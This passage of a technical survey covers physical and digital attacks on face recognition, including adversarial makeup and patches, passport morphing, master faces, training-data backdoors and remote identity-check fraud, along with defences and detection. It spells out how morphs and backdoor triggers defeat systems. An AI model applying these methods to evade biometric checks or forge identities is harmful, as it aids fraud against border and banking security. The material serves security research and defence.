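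Makeup is harder for a guard to notice. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) calculated which parts of a face mattered most to one network, FaceNet. They added everyday makeup to those parts of a photograph until the network no longer recognised the person, and a makeup artist then copied the result onto the real face. Twenty people aged 20 to 28 walked down a corridor past two cameras connected to a different network, ArcFace. With this makeup, the system recognised them in 1.22% of the frames in which it found a face, compared with 47.57% without makeup and 33.73% with random makeup of similar or greater intensity. The gap between the two kinds of makeup shows that placement mattered more than amount.

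Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, tried the harder task of impersonating someone to commercial systems whose workings they did not know. They computed the shape and colours of a patch covering the eyes and nose, printed it in resin and pasted it onto the attacker's face. With 50 pairs of attacker and victim, the patches got past four commercial spoof detectors in 41 to 48 cases. They then tested two phones and two access control systems, all with depth cameras and some with infrared cameras as well. The attackers passed the first device in 23 of 50 cases, although its face comparison alone would have accepted 33. They passed the other three in 6, 7 and 3 of 10 cases.

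It is unclear how much of this success came from the adversarial pattern. The calculation started from the victim's own facial shape and colouring, so the patch already resembled the victim. In a purely digital test against a commercial service, starting this way instead of from random noise raised the success rate from 45% to 85%. The physical tests compared the patch only with the attacker's bare face, not with a plain printed copy of the victim's eyes and nose, which would have shown how much the optimisation added.

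### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Three recent evasion experiments used a wider range of targets. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) printed the same grey patch for everyone to wear on the forehead. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) painted stripes and chevrons on people's faces. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) had each volunteer hold a phone near the mouth, displaying a pattern made for that person.

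| Test | People | Target | What the attacker knew | Worn? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaznacheev and colleagues | 10 | ArcFace, FaceNet | Similarity scores from ArcFace, nothing about FaceNet | Yes | ArcFace misidentified 63–72% of video frames, FaceNet 92–99% |
| Borsukiewicz and colleagues | 20 | Ten research networks | One network in full, and simulated results for all ten | Yes | Best pattern cut mean accuracy from 99.5% to 80.2% |
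| Leonenkova and colleagues | 5 | One commercial camera | Nothing about the camera's network | No | Camera failed to identify the user in 48–56% of trials |

The high figures for FaceNet, a network from 2015, reflect the network's weakness as much as the patch's effectiveness. In a digital version of the test, Kaznacheev and colleagues pasted a piece of another person's forehead onto each face, without optimising it. This fooled FaceNet about two-thirds of the time and ArcFace only about 6% of the time. The paper also lists physical test results for outdoor daylight, which contradicts its limitations section, where the test is said to have taken place under controlled indoor conditions.

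The face paint experiment by Borsukiewicz and colleagues provides the best evidence of how well newer networks resist such patterns. They used 1,120 photographs to test ten networks, including three based on transformers, a more recent design. The most effective pattern lowered the accuracy of the two versions of FaceNet to about 50%, but all three transformers stayed above 90%. The transformer that the researchers had used to compute this pattern scored 90.7%. A random painted pattern lowered the average accuracy only to 94.9%.

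Before painting anybody in that experiment, the researchers used an image generator to apply the pattern to photographs, and predicted an average accuracy of 26.2%. The average on real faces was 80.2%. The simulation was more useful for ranking patterns and networks than for predicting success rates.

In the phone experiment, the camera's software still detected a face but could not identify it. A blank screen or a random pattern did not have this effect. Each method had 125 trials, but with only five volunteers, the trials are far from independent. Leonenkova and colleagues expected not to need the smoothness penalty, because a phone can show fine detail that a printer cannot. But on the real camera, the version with the penalty did slightly better, at 56% against 48%. The researchers did not test any defences, and anyone watching would have seen the phone.

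### Patterns that work on unknown networks

A pattern designed on the attacker's own network keeps more of its effect on an unknown network when the two are more alike. In the linear example, suppose the two networks have weight vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of ρ. If the attacker changes the image along the first network's weights, the second network's score shifts by ρ times as much as the first's. At ρ = 0.3, the pattern has 30% of its original effect. Networks that learn the same task from similar photographs tend to rely on similar features, so some of the effect often carries over.

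Yang and colleagues used digital tests with 400 pairs of faces to measure how much less often a pattern works on networks it wasn't computed against. A flat, glasses-shaped pattern computed against ArcFace achieved impersonation in 99% of cases on ArcFace, 35% to 49% on three other research networks and 16% on a commercial service. Their three-dimensional version succeeded in 96.5% of cases on ArcFace and 54% on the commercial service.

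Yang and colleagues attribute the better transfer to a restriction on the search. They adjusted a smaller set of numbers that describe realistic human faces, rather than freely moving thousands of points on the surface, so the result was less likely to depend on quirks of a single network. Other experiments also suggest that restricting the search helps transfer. When Kaznacheev and colleagues allowed colour as well as grey in their patch, digital success on FaceNet fell from 86% to 58%. But it also fell on ArcFace, so part of the loss must come from the larger search being harder to complete. An attacker can also compute one pattern against several networks at once, as Leonenkova and colleagues did with three.

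Evasion generally transfers between networks more easily than impersonation. An evader can move the embedding in any direction, as long as it ends up far enough from where it started. An impersonator has to reach one particular person's embedding, and the direction toward it may differ between networks.

### Infrared and projected light

Light can put a pattern on a face without paint or paper. Many camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see. *Invisible Mask* (2018) describes a small wearable device that uses this light. It reports a success rate of over 70% for finding a pattern that infrared light could produce, using a large dataset of faces. This rate does not measure how often real attempts got past a camera. A filter that blocks infrared light would stop the attack, but the camera could then no longer use infrared to see in the dark or detect screens.

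A projector can produce more detailed patterns in visible light, but the attacker first has to align them with the face. The 2022 survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* describes a test on 50 people in which projected patterns fooled two open-source systems and one commercial system.

Projected light can only brighten skin, so it works best in dim surroundings. If a projector adds 200 lux (a unit of illumination) to a face in an office lit at 300 lux, it brightens the skin by 67%. Outdoors at 20,000 lux, the same projector brightens it by 1%. Borsukiewicz and colleagues consider the equipment and the need for controlled lighting serious limits on projection.

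### Training on attacks and masking suspicious regions

Adversarial training exposes the network to attacks while it is still learning. The developer looks for the weights θ that minimise the average over all training pictures of

max over r in R of loss(θ, x + r)

R is the set of changes that the developer wants the network to withstand. At each training step, the developer finds the most damaging change in R and then adjusts the weights so that the network still recognises the person. If finding that change takes ten gradient calculations, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

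The protection is reliable only against changes like those in R, so a network trained on patterned glasses may remain vulnerable to makeup. The training can also raise error rates on ordinary photographs, because it teaches the network to ignore changes that may resemble real differences between people. Sharif and colleagues cite early experiments in which training on attacks only slightly increased the size of the change needed to fool a network. Yang and colleagues suggest using their printed faces as training material. None of the seven physical tests described here includes results for an adversarially trained face network, so they don't measure how much the method would help.

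Another approach is to have software mark the pixels that belong to glasses, a hat or a sticker, so that the network calculates the embedding from the rest of the image. This should work well against a forehead patch, since Kaznacheev and colleagues found that most of their patch's effect came from a narrow band above the eyebrows. But each masked region leaves less of the face to compare, so the FNMR rises for honest people who wear glasses. Makeup is a different problem because it covers the features that the network needs. At a staffed checkpoint, staff can simply ask people to take off their hats and glasses.

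### Certified bounds on patches

Certified defences can guarantee that no pattern below a certain size will change the decision, whatever its colours. One way is to make a separate decision from each of many small parts of the picture and take a vote.

Suppose a system cuts a face image 112 pixels wide into 16 vertical strips, each 7 pixels wide. It compares each strip with the same strip of the reference photograph and accepts the person if at least nine match. A patch 28 pixels wide can touch at most five strips. If 14 strips of a genuine user's face match without the patch, at least nine still match with it, and the system recognises them. If only three strips of an impostor's face match, a patch can raise the total to at most eight, and the system still rejects them. This holds whatever the patch looks like, so nobody has to test thousands of patterns.

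The guarantee holds only under certain conditions. A 28-pixel square covers about 6% of the image, nearly the same area as Sharif and colleagues' frames, but glasses stretch across the whole face and could affect almost every strip. Face paint exceeds any reasonable size limit. A patch might also disrupt the software that locates the eyes and aligns the face, which would change every strip. Above all, a strip 7 pixels wide contains little information about identity, so predictions from single strips will be wrong much more often than predictions from the whole face, and there is no guarantee for a face when the vote is close.

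### Several networks, more cameras and human staff

A system that verifies identities can run two recognition networks and accept a person only if both find a match, so that an impersonator has to fool both. This causes more false rejections. A watchlist needs the opposite rule, with an alarm if either network finds a match, which causes more false alarms.

Adding a weak network achieves little. In the outdoor test by Kaznacheev and colleagues, using the smaller of their two face databases, ArcFace misidentified 65.5% of frames and FaceNet 96%. Even if their errors were independent, both networks would misidentify about 63% of frames (0.655 × 0.96). Replacing an old network with a more robust one would probably help more, judging by how well the transformers performed against face paint.

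A second camera can photograph the face from an angle that hides a sticker or patch. This may not stop an attacker who has planned for different poses, and Guetta and colleagues' makeup worked with two cameras at different angles. Depth and infrared cameras add a different kind of evidence, though Yang and colleagues' attackers still got past some devices that had them.

People easily spot some of these attacks. A guard would probably question a phone held over the mouth or chevrons painted across the cheeks, and a printed nose may look odd from close up. Natural makeup would attract less attention. Guetta and colleagues compared the intensity of their makeup using a formula for colourfulness, but this does not show whether a guard would notice it. If a camera is unattended, people can spot these attacks only by reviewing its pictures.

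### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Developers sometimes test a defence by running old attack patterns through it. This shows only that the defence stops patterns whose designers did not know about it. An attacker who knows about the defence can design a pattern to evade it. For example, if a detector gives each picture a suspicion score d, the attacker can add γ × d to the sum that the search minimises, where γ sets the score's weight. The attacker then searches for a pattern that moves the embedding and keeps the suspicion score low.

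Some defences seem strong only because they interfere with the attacker's calculation. If the system rounds every colour to one of a few values before the comparison, for example, a tiny change in a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show the attacker how to change the pattern. Effective patterns may still exist. Kaznacheev and colleagues found theirs without gradients, by trying random blobs and keeping those that lowered the similarity score. They needed about 10,000 queries, which would take 17 minutes at ten queries a second. Hiding the scores would not stop an attacker from using a pattern computed on a different network.

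In a fair test, therefore, the testers have the complete design of the defence, compute new patterns against it, and report the success of the best one. The published physical tests fall short of this. Yang and colleagues gave their patches a realistic shape to get past spoof detectors, but did not compute them against the detectors they tested. The three experiments from 2025 and 2026 report no results for dedicated defences.

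### Why laboratory rates do not carry over

A success rate depends on the match threshold, which varies between installations. For this reason, Komkov and Petiushko declined to give a success rate. They note that on one benchmark the ArcFace threshold ranges from 0.328 at a false match rate of one in ten to 0.823 at one in a thousand. An evader with a similarity score of 0.5 would be recognised at the first setting and missed at the second. Several of the painted volunteers in Borsukiewicz and colleagues' study said they could not unlock their own phones, even though most of the research networks still recognised most of the faces. The researchers suggest that phones use particularly strict thresholds.

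Rates per video frame are also easy to misread. Guetta and colleagues set their system to raise an alarm after seven recognised frames. If a camera captures 100 frames of a person's face, a recognition rate of 1.22% gives about one recognised frame and no alarm. A patch that fools the network in 65% of frames leaves 35 frames, which are enough for an alarm if their scores exceed the threshold.

The samples are also small. Yang and colleagues recorded seven successes in ten attempts on one device, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93% for the true success rate. The participants were volunteers, often helped by a researcher or makeup artist who applied the pattern, and many stood or walked where the experimenters told them to. A real attacker may have less help and worse lighting, but can also practise for weeks and discard the patterns that fail.

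The consequences of a failed match depend on where the camera is. An automatic border gate sends a traveller it does not recognise to an officer. A watchlist camera raises no alarm when it fails to recognise a passer-by, so the operator has no record from which to count failures.

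## Doctored photographs in passports, databases and training sets

A border gate compares the traveller with a photograph taken months or years earlier. If that photograph is false, an attacker can show the camera an undisguised face and still pass as somebody else. Doctored photographs can also enter the databases that police search and the sets that developers use to train their networks.

### Two people, one passport

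*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) described how a morph could let two people travel on one document. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), NIST's guide for passport and border agencies, identifies this as the first academic account of the attack.

Suppose a wanted man has an accomplice of similar age and appearance who is not on any watchlist. They blend their two portraits, and the accomplice applies for a passport with the result. The official sees a photograph that resembles the applicant and approves it. The passport office prints a genuine passport with the accomplice's name and the blended face, and the wanted man travels on it. Examining the paper or the chip will not expose him, because the passport office issued the document.

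Simple morphing software marks matching points on both faces, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It moves each point to a position between the two originals:

p = (1 − α) p_A + α p_B

Here p_A and p_B are the positions of the point in the two photographs, and α is the second person's share. With equal shares (α = 0.5), a mouth corner that is 100 pixels from the left edge in one portrait and 110 in the other ends up at 105. The software then blends the colours in the same proportion. Faint double edges can appear around the irises, nostrils or lips where the faces do not line up exactly. An attacker can hide these by retouching the picture or by printing and rescanning it. Newer software uses AI image generators, which produce a new face instead of averaging the two originals. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* reports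 that Kiran Raja of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology finds morphs from diffusion models the hardest to detect.

Making a usable morph takes little skill. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4A*, paired strangers of the same sex and birthplace whose ages differed by no more than a year. They made 40,799 morphs automatically and compared each with other photographs of both contributors, using several face recognition algorithms set to a false match rate of one in a thousand. Every algorithm matched 21,393 of the morphs, or 52%, to both people. A real attacker can look for an accomplice who resembles them more than a random person of the same age would.

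NIST slides on morph detection report that in 2018 a member of a German activist group obtained a passport with a morph that contained the face of Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief. The slides also report that Slovenian border police detected more than 40 morphs between 2020 and November 2022. Nobody knows how common morphs are, because agencies without detection software find only the ones that turn up in ordinary police and immigration work.

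### The midpoint between two faces

The geometry of embeddings explains why one picture can match two people. Let a and b be the embeddings of two strangers, each scaled to length 1. In a space of several hundred dimensions, two unrelated directions are usually close to a right angle, so a · b is near zero. The ideal morph has an embedding m halfway between them:

m = (a + b) / ‖a + b‖

If a and b are exactly at right angles, the sum has length √2, and the similarity between the morph and the first person is

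s(m, a) = (a · a + b · a) / √2 = 1 / √2 ≈ 0.71

The similarity to the second person is the same. If the contributors resemble each other, with a similarity of c, both similarities rise to √((1 + c)/2). For c = 0.3 this is 0.81, so an attacker benefits from finding a lookalike.

These scores are far above the thresholds that recognition systems commonly use. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022) gives the threshold for an FMR of one in 10,000 as a distance of 1.12 between embeddings, for a group of recent research networks. For embeddings of length 1, a distance r corresponds to a cosine similarity of 1 − r²/2, so this threshold is a similarity of 0.37. An ideal morph scores nearly twice that with both contributors, so a morph can fall well short of the ideal and still match both.

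A passport needs a photograph, so a point halfway between two embeddings has to be turned into an image. Averaging two pictures does not guarantee an embedding at the midpoint. In *Worst-Case Morphs*, Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis (2021) instead calculated the worst possible embedding and used a mapping from embeddings back to images to produce a face for it. They came close to the theoretical limit when they knew the recognition system, and the resulting pictures also fooled systems they had not used. *Approximating Optimal Morphing Attacks using Template Inversion* (2024) takes a similar approach with two networks trained to reconstruct a face from its embedding.

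### Do better recognisers accept more morphs?

The usual measure of a recogniser's weakness is the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR), the share of morphs that match both contributors. For N morphs and a match threshold T,

MMPMR(T) = (number of morphs with min(s_A, s_B) ≥ T) / N

where s_A and s_B are the morph's similarities to new photographs of the two people. At T = 0.6, a morph with scores of 0.8 and 0.5 does not count, because the second person could not use the passport.

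In the 2022 test by Ngan and colleagues, the more accurate algorithms also tended to have a higher MMPMR. Those that wrongly rejected no more than 0.3% of genuine pairs, at an FMR of one in 10,000, were prone to match a morph to both contributors. An accurate network must recognise a person despite changes in age, lighting and expression, and the network processes a morph much like an ordinary photograph of somebody who has changed a little. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, Mei Ngan of NIST showed at a workshop in May 2026 that the algorithms of five leading developers had become much less likely to miss genuine matches over seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little or not at all.

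But this comparison holds the FMR constant, and holding the rate of rejected genuine pairs constant instead can reverse the result. *Robustness of Facial Recognition to GAN-based Face-morphing Attacks* (2020) compares an algorithm from 2017 with one from 2019, using morphs that an image generator made from the midpoint between two faces. At an FMR of one in 100,000, the older algorithm accepted 1.99% of the morphs and the newer one accepted 2.96%. When both were set to reject 0.73% of genuine pairs, the older one still accepted 1.99%, but the newer one accepted only 0.07%.

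A better network gives genuine pairs higher scores and strangers lower ones, which leaves a wide gap between the two groups. Owners tend to set the threshold near the bottom of that gap to avoid rejecting customers, so morphs, which score within the gap, pass. Owners could instead improve security by raising the threshold. Rejecting the idealised morph of two strangers would require a threshold above 0.71. Whether a border agency could tolerate that depends on how many honest travellers score below it, for instance because their passport photograph is nine years old.

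Ngan also suggested at the workshop that morphs might stop being a problem if developers could build a network that tells twins apart. Such a network would have to rely on fine details that even close relatives do not share, and a morph lacks some of each contributor's details.

The MMPMR does not measure how many attempts an attacker needs or whether a morph works on several systems. The international standard ISO/IEC 20059:2025 covers both with morphing attack potential, a table showing how many morphs match at least a given number of new photographs on at least a given number of systems. Morphs that match nearly every photograph on nearly every system are the most dangerous.

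### Detecting a morph with and without a live photograph

An agency can add a separate morph detector instead of changing the recogniser. The detector's morph miss rate is the share of morphs it classifies as genuine, and its false detection rate is the share of genuine photographs it classifies as morphs. These two error rates correspond to the APCER and BPCER of a spoof detector. *FATE MORPH*, the web page for NIST's continuing test, now calls them MACER and BSCER, after the terms in the new standard.

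A single-image detector has only the suspect photograph, as when an application arrives by post, and checks it for traces of manipulation such as blurred skin or unnatural noise. A differential detector compares the face in the suspect photograph with the face in one known to be genuine, usually taken at the border gate, and checks for differences that suggest a second person.

The midpoint calculation shows how the additional photograph helps. If m is the embedding of the passport photograph and a is that of the traveller in front of the camera, the detector can remove the traveller's share:

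√2 m − a = b

For an ideal morph of two strangers, the remainder is the accomplice's embedding. For a genuine passport, m is about equal to a, and the remainder, 0.41a, still points toward the traveller. Real photographs never fit the equation this closely, because ageing and poor lighting also separate m from a. Researchers at the University of Twente are developing software that applies a similar method to images to try to reconstruct the accomplice's face.

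| Type of detector | What it needs | Best results that NIST reported in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-image, morphing software known from training | The suspect photograph | Up to 100% of morphs detected |
| Single-image, unfamiliar morphing software | The suspect photograph | Detection can fall well below 40% |
| Differential | The suspect photograph and a genuine one | 72% to 90% detected, depending on the software |

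These figures come from NIST's August 2025 announcement of its guidelines, which gives a false detection rate of 1% for the 100% figure. The differential detectors are more dependable because developers usually build them on face recognition networks, which compare identities. A single-image detector that has learned the marks left by one program may find none in another program's output.

Single-image detection was already weak in July 2020, when *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) reported that such detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs at a false detection rate of 1%. One exception was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of a set of morphs made with the same university's techniques. When photographs had been printed and scanned, most detectors classified the majority of them as morphs, including the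 genuine ones, and were therefore useless to an office that accepts paper applications.

Training single-image detectors on imitation flaws can make them less dependent on particular software. A team at the University of Ljubljana takes ordinary photographs and adds the kinds of marks that morphing leaves, without making any morphs. Biometric Update reports that this improved detection of unfamiliar, high-quality morphs. Other researchers are trying to use the short video of a traveller at a border gate instead of one frame, which lets the software give less weight to blurred or badly lit frames. A 2026 competition for this method drew 24 valid entries.

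The false detection rate may determine whether an agency can use any of these methods. Suppose a passport office receives 10,000 applications a day and one of them contains a morph. At a false detection rate of 1%, staff would have to investigate about 100 genuine photographs a day. At 0.3%, the rate at which NIST now compares detectors on its website, they would have to investigate about 30. In May 2026 Ngan described a leading differential detector that would catch about 72% of morphs while flagging 1% of genuine photographs. She suggested running such software in the background and investigating flagged cases afterwards, so that a false detection would not stop a traveller at the gate.

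If the detector runs at the gate, its errors add to those of the face comparison. Ngan and Grother suggest that an airport could loosen the match threshold to compensate, but this would let more ordinary impostors through. They also suggest skipping morph detection for passports from countries that take the photographs under supervision.

### Searching earlier passport photographs

Many passport offices search their databases for people who have applied under another name. The same search can help find morphs when somebody renews a passport. A genuine new photograph should match the applicant's earlier pictures with very high scores, while a morph gets lower scores and may also match pictures of the other person blended into it.

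Ngan and colleagues tested this with a database of 1.6 million people. They trained a small neural network to predict whether each new photograph was a morph, using the two highest scores from its search. The table shows the results of their best classifiers.

| Photographs already in the database | Morphs caught at a 0.1% false detection rate | Morphs caught at a 1% false detection rate |
|---|---|---|
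| Several of the applicant | 83% | 98% |
| One each of the applicant and the other contributor | 74% | 92% |
| One of the applicant, none of the other contributor | 65% | 77% |

At a false detection rate of 0.1%, this was better than many of the differential detectors NIST had tested by then. However, all the morphs came from one program, and the researchers had kept only those that fooled every algorithm in their preliminary check.

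The method does not work for first applications. When the database held no earlier photograph of the applicant, the best classifier caught only 0.2% of morphs at a false detection rate of 0.1%. An attacker whose accomplice has never had a passport is therefore likely to escape detection.

### What an official can see

People are poor at recognising morphs of strangers. In a study that David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde described at the 2026 workshop, untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of equal-share morphs as pictures of the fraudster. Telling them about morphs beforehand improved the result by only 10%, and other studies found no advantage for people who check faces for a living. Robertson recommends choosing border staff with an exceptional natural ability to recognise unfamiliar faces.

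An official who already suspects a passport photograph can compare the ears, scars and moles in it with the traveller's. Ngan and Grother advise this because morphing software often blends only the inner part of the face and takes the hair and ears from one contributor. A missing mole is weak evidence by itself, since make-up can cover it and a surgeon can remove it. A digital file may also contain the date, the camera model or even the name of the morphing software, although a careful attacker will delete this.

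The official can also take a new, high-quality photograph of the traveller. Suppose it scores 0.95 against the picture from the gate, so the camera and lighting are adequate, but only 0.65 against the passport. If the passport is two years old and honest travellers with passports of that age usually score above 0.85, the low score suggests a morph. If it is nine years old, ageing might explain the difference. When the passport contains fingerprints, they can settle the question more reliably, because officials usually collect them in person.

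### Taking the photograph under supervision

All these checks matter less if the applicant cannot supply an edited picture. Ngan and Grother call keeping morphs out of the system one of the most effective defences. In the most trusted arrangement, a trained employee photographs the applicant and sends the picture directly to the passport office. An agency can certify photographers in town halls and post offices so that applicants don't have to travel far.

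Since May 2025, Germany has not accepted ordinary paper photographs from passport applicants. They have their picture taken at the passport office, or a registered photographer sends it to the authorities over a secure connection. The activist who obtained a passport with Mogherini's features in 2018 would now have to deceive or recruit the photographer.

Supervising new photographs does not affect documents that are already in circulation. A ten-year passport issued in April 2025 remains valid until 2035, and border officers also see passports from countries that still accept applicants' own photographs. Unattended photo booths are a weaker safeguard than a trained employee. A booth has to protect the file from tampering and detect presentation attacks, such as an applicant holding up a tablet that displays the morph. Remote identity checks are also vulnerable to morphs inserted into the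 data stream after the camera.

### One face for many people

A photograph can combine more than two people, but each additional person weakens the match with the others. If k embeddings of length 1 are all at right angles to one another, their normalised midpoint has a similarity of

s = 1 / √k

with each of them. The similarity is 0.58 for three people, 0.5 for four and 0.32 for ten. No other point does better for all ten, because the squares of its similarities to k perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than 1. With a threshold T, one face can therefore match at most 1/T² such people. At the threshold of 0.37 given above, that is seven people. At 0.30, which corresponds to an FMR of one in a thousand for the same networks, it is ten or eleven, depending on rounding.

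Surprisingly, researchers have claimed to produce "master faces" that match a large part of the population. Someone with such a face could try to enter many accounts without knowing what their owners look like. *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf, 2021) describes a search for these faces using an image generator that turns a list of 512 numbers into a realistic portrait. The program produced a batch of faces, counted how many people each one matched, and used the most successful to choose the next batch. A small neural network predicted which candidates were worth testing.

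The researchers optimised each face on 4,038 people from a public collection and tested it on 1,711 others. Their best single face matched 17% to 22% of the test group, depending on which of three recognition networks they used. At a false match rate (FMR) of about one in a thousand, an ordinary face would match about 0.1% of strangers. They then ran the search repeatedly on the whole collection of 5,749 people, each time leaving out those already matched. Nine faces covered 64% of the collection on one network and 44% on each of the other two, but this time the researchers tested the faces on the same people they had used to optimise them.

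A face that matches 17% of 1,711 people matches about 290 of them. If those people's embeddings were at right angles to each other, one face could match that many only with a threshold below 0.06. The embeddings must therefore have been crowded together in parts of the space. The collection may have contributed to this, since only 22% of its faces are women's. Many of the master faces look like elderly men, and Shmelkin and colleagues suggest that the older white men in the collection vary less than the younger ones, so that one face can match more of them.

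Terhörst and colleagues tested the published master faces from this team and another on six newer networks, dating from 2019 to 2021, and three larger sets of photographs. At a false match rate of one in a thousand, each face matched on average only 0.01% to 0.31% of the people. The scores looked much like those between strangers. The faces did no better on the collection used to optimise them, which suggests that they depended more on peculiarities of particular networks than on those of the people.

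Terhörst and colleagues also calculated what share of people a master face could match if a network separated everyone perfectly, so that no two people matched each other. The share was insignificant for embeddings of 128 or 512 numbers. This is a rough estimate, because they solved the problem only for embeddings of three to ten numbers and extrapolated from there.

Their experiment shows that old master faces do not carry over to newer networks, but it leaves open whether someone could make new ones for those networks. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks*, a 2022 follow-up, extends the original method to more recent networks, a more racially diverse test set and systems that also measure the shape of the face.

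More recently, Paik (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, used only legitimate access to commercial face recognition services, without knowing how they worked. Within at most 30 login attempts, master faces raised the rate of successful impersonation to as much as 9.5 times what the false match rate (FMR) predicts. If the FMR is one in 100,000, thirty attempts with ordinary strangers' faces have a 0.03% chance of success, and master faces would raise that to less than 0.3%. At an FMR of one in a thousand, the same factor would raise the chance from 3% to 28%. A strict threshold and a limit of a few attempts therefore remain useful against master faces, which must also pass any liveness check.

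### Backdoors in the training data

The attacks described so far leave the recognition network unchanged, but an attacker who can add pictures to the training data can change what the network learns. One result can be a backdoor, a hidden association between a trigger, such as a particular pair of glasses, and a wrong answer. The attacker chooses an everyday object as the trigger in advance and training makes the network respond to it, whereas the adversarial patterns in the previous section require the attacker to find colours that exploit an existing network.

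Suppose a company trains a network to recognise its employees, and the attacker adds photographs of various people in red-framed glasses, all labelled as the director. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the total error on both groups of pictures:

Σ loss(θ, genuine picture, correct name) + Σ loss(θ, picture with red glasses, "director")

The people in the second group have little in common except the glasses, so the easiest way to reduce their error is to associate red frames with the director. In a simplified network, the score for "director" might be

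s = s₀ + 0.5z

where s₀ depends on the face, and z is 1 if the glasses are present and 0 if they are not. A stranger with s₀ = 0.1 scores 0.6 in red glasses and passes a threshold of 0.4. Without the glasses, z is zero and nothing changes. A test on ordinary photographs will therefore report normal error rates. Such associations can also arise by accident, as Sharif and colleagues suspected in the case of the man who wore glasses in his training pictures.

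A physical trigger has to work under more varied conditions than a mark added to an image file. It must stay visible when the wearer turns and fall within the part of the picture that the network processes. An earring, for example, may disappear when the software crops the picture around the eyes, nose and mouth. Glasses are more reliable because they sit close to the points the software uses to align the face. The training pictures also need to show the object from several angles and in different light, or the network may learn to recognise only one view of it.

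Most modern recognition systems present another obstacle, because the attacker cannot attach a trigger to someone who does not appear in the training data. The company in the example trains its network on a fixed list of employees, but a commercial supplier usually trains on one set of people and sells the network to customers, such as banks, that enrol entirely different ones. The attacker can instead try to make the network give everyone who wears the trigger nearly the same embedding. If an accomplice then enrols while wearing it, other people wearing it will match the accomplice's reference.

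For the attack to work, the face detector must also find a face, the alignment step must not distort the trigger, and any quality check must accept the picture. A backdoor that depends on tinted lenses is useless if the quality check rejects them. But developers train several of these stages separately, so there is more than one training set to corrupt. A backdoor in the face detector could make it misplace the eyes whenever the trigger appears. The recognition network would then receive a badly aligned face and might fail to identify the wearer, even though nobody had tampered with that network.

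Inspecting a random sample of the training data offers limited protection. If 1,000 of a million pictures are doctored, an inspector who looks at 500 has a 61% chance of seeing none of them (0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 0.61). A better method is to examine the pictures that an independent recognition network labels differently, which should include a picture of a stranger labelled as the director. Detection is harder if the attacker uses genuine pictures of the target wearing the object, because their labels are correct.

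Developers can also test the finished network by photographing many people in the same glasses, hat or scarf and checking whether the network confuses them with one another. The test finds a backdoor only if one of the accessories is close to the trigger. Before training, developers can reduce the risk by recording where each picture came from, but those who collect millions of pictures from the internet can rarely verify them all. Checkpoint staff can also stop many triggers by having people take off hats and glasses, even without knowing which object the attacker chose.

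### Altering photographs to avoid recognition

Some people alter photographs of themselves for protection. Companies have collected pictures from social media and other websites to build searchable databases of faces, usually without asking the people shown. Two research tools, Fawkes and LowKey, make small changes to a photograph before its owner publishes it. Friends still see a normal portrait, but the changes are meant to make a facial recognition network produce a misleading embedding.

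The calculation is similar to the one for adversarial glasses, but it can change the whole picture and must keep the visible difference below a set limit. Fawkes moves the picture's embedding toward a different person's, while LowKey moves it away from the owner's without targeting anyone in particular.

The stored reference photograph is altered, and the probe later used to search for a match is an ordinary one. Suppose a company stores an altered portrait under a woman's name and then searches for her using a picture from a street camera. If the two embeddings have a similarity of 0.2 and the match threshold is 0.37, the search misses her even if she wears no disguise.

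One unaltered photograph may undo the protection that altering the others provides, because a search can return a person based on their best-matching picture. If a company has 20 photographs of somebody and each has an independent 95% chance of being altered, the chance that all 20 are altered is 36%. Friends, employers and newspapers also publish photographs, and older pictures may already be in the database.

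Radiya-Dixit and colleagues raised the more fundamental objection that later recognition models undo the protection. Someone who publishes an altered photograph has to choose the alteration using the networks available at the time, but the company can keep the picture and process it again whenever it obtains a new network. If the alteration has little effect on that network, the old photograph becomes a usable reference, and the person who published it cannot replace the company's copy.

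If an alteration tool is public, the company can also use it to alter many labelled photographs and train a network to give the altered and original versions similar embeddings. The person in the photograph would then need a new alteration that works against the retrained network. An attacker with patterned glasses can print a different pair after the system changes, but a photograph published five years ago still has its original alteration.

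## Fake video fed into remote identity checks

A bank that opens accounts online has to verify customers' identities without meeting them. The customer photographs a passport or identity card with a phone and records a short selfie video, often while following instructions to blink or turn their head. Software then checks the document, runs a liveness check on the video, and compares the face in the video with the portrait on the document. Banks call this a know-your-customer (KYC) check. Carta says European rules on money laundering and electronic identity have sped up its adoption by banks, insurers, health services and governments.

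In a remote identity check, the applicant supplies both the pictures and the phone that takes them, whereas at a border gate the state owns the camera. An attacker with a stolen passport has to produce a video of its real owner, but one who forges the document can choose the portrait, so the video only has to match the forgery.

Some forgers don't need fake video. *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the US research organisation MITRE, describes a man who put photographs of himself in wigs on fake driving licences in other people's names. He then wore the matching wig in each selfie. The document check failed to detect the fake licences, and the face comparison correctly found the same man in both pictures. Between October 2020 and December 2021 he filed at least 180 false claims for unemployment benefit in California and received at least $3.4 million. In May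 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud. Fake video is useful to attackers who hold somebody else's genuine document, or who do not want to give the bank a picture of their own face.

### Three points where the video can change

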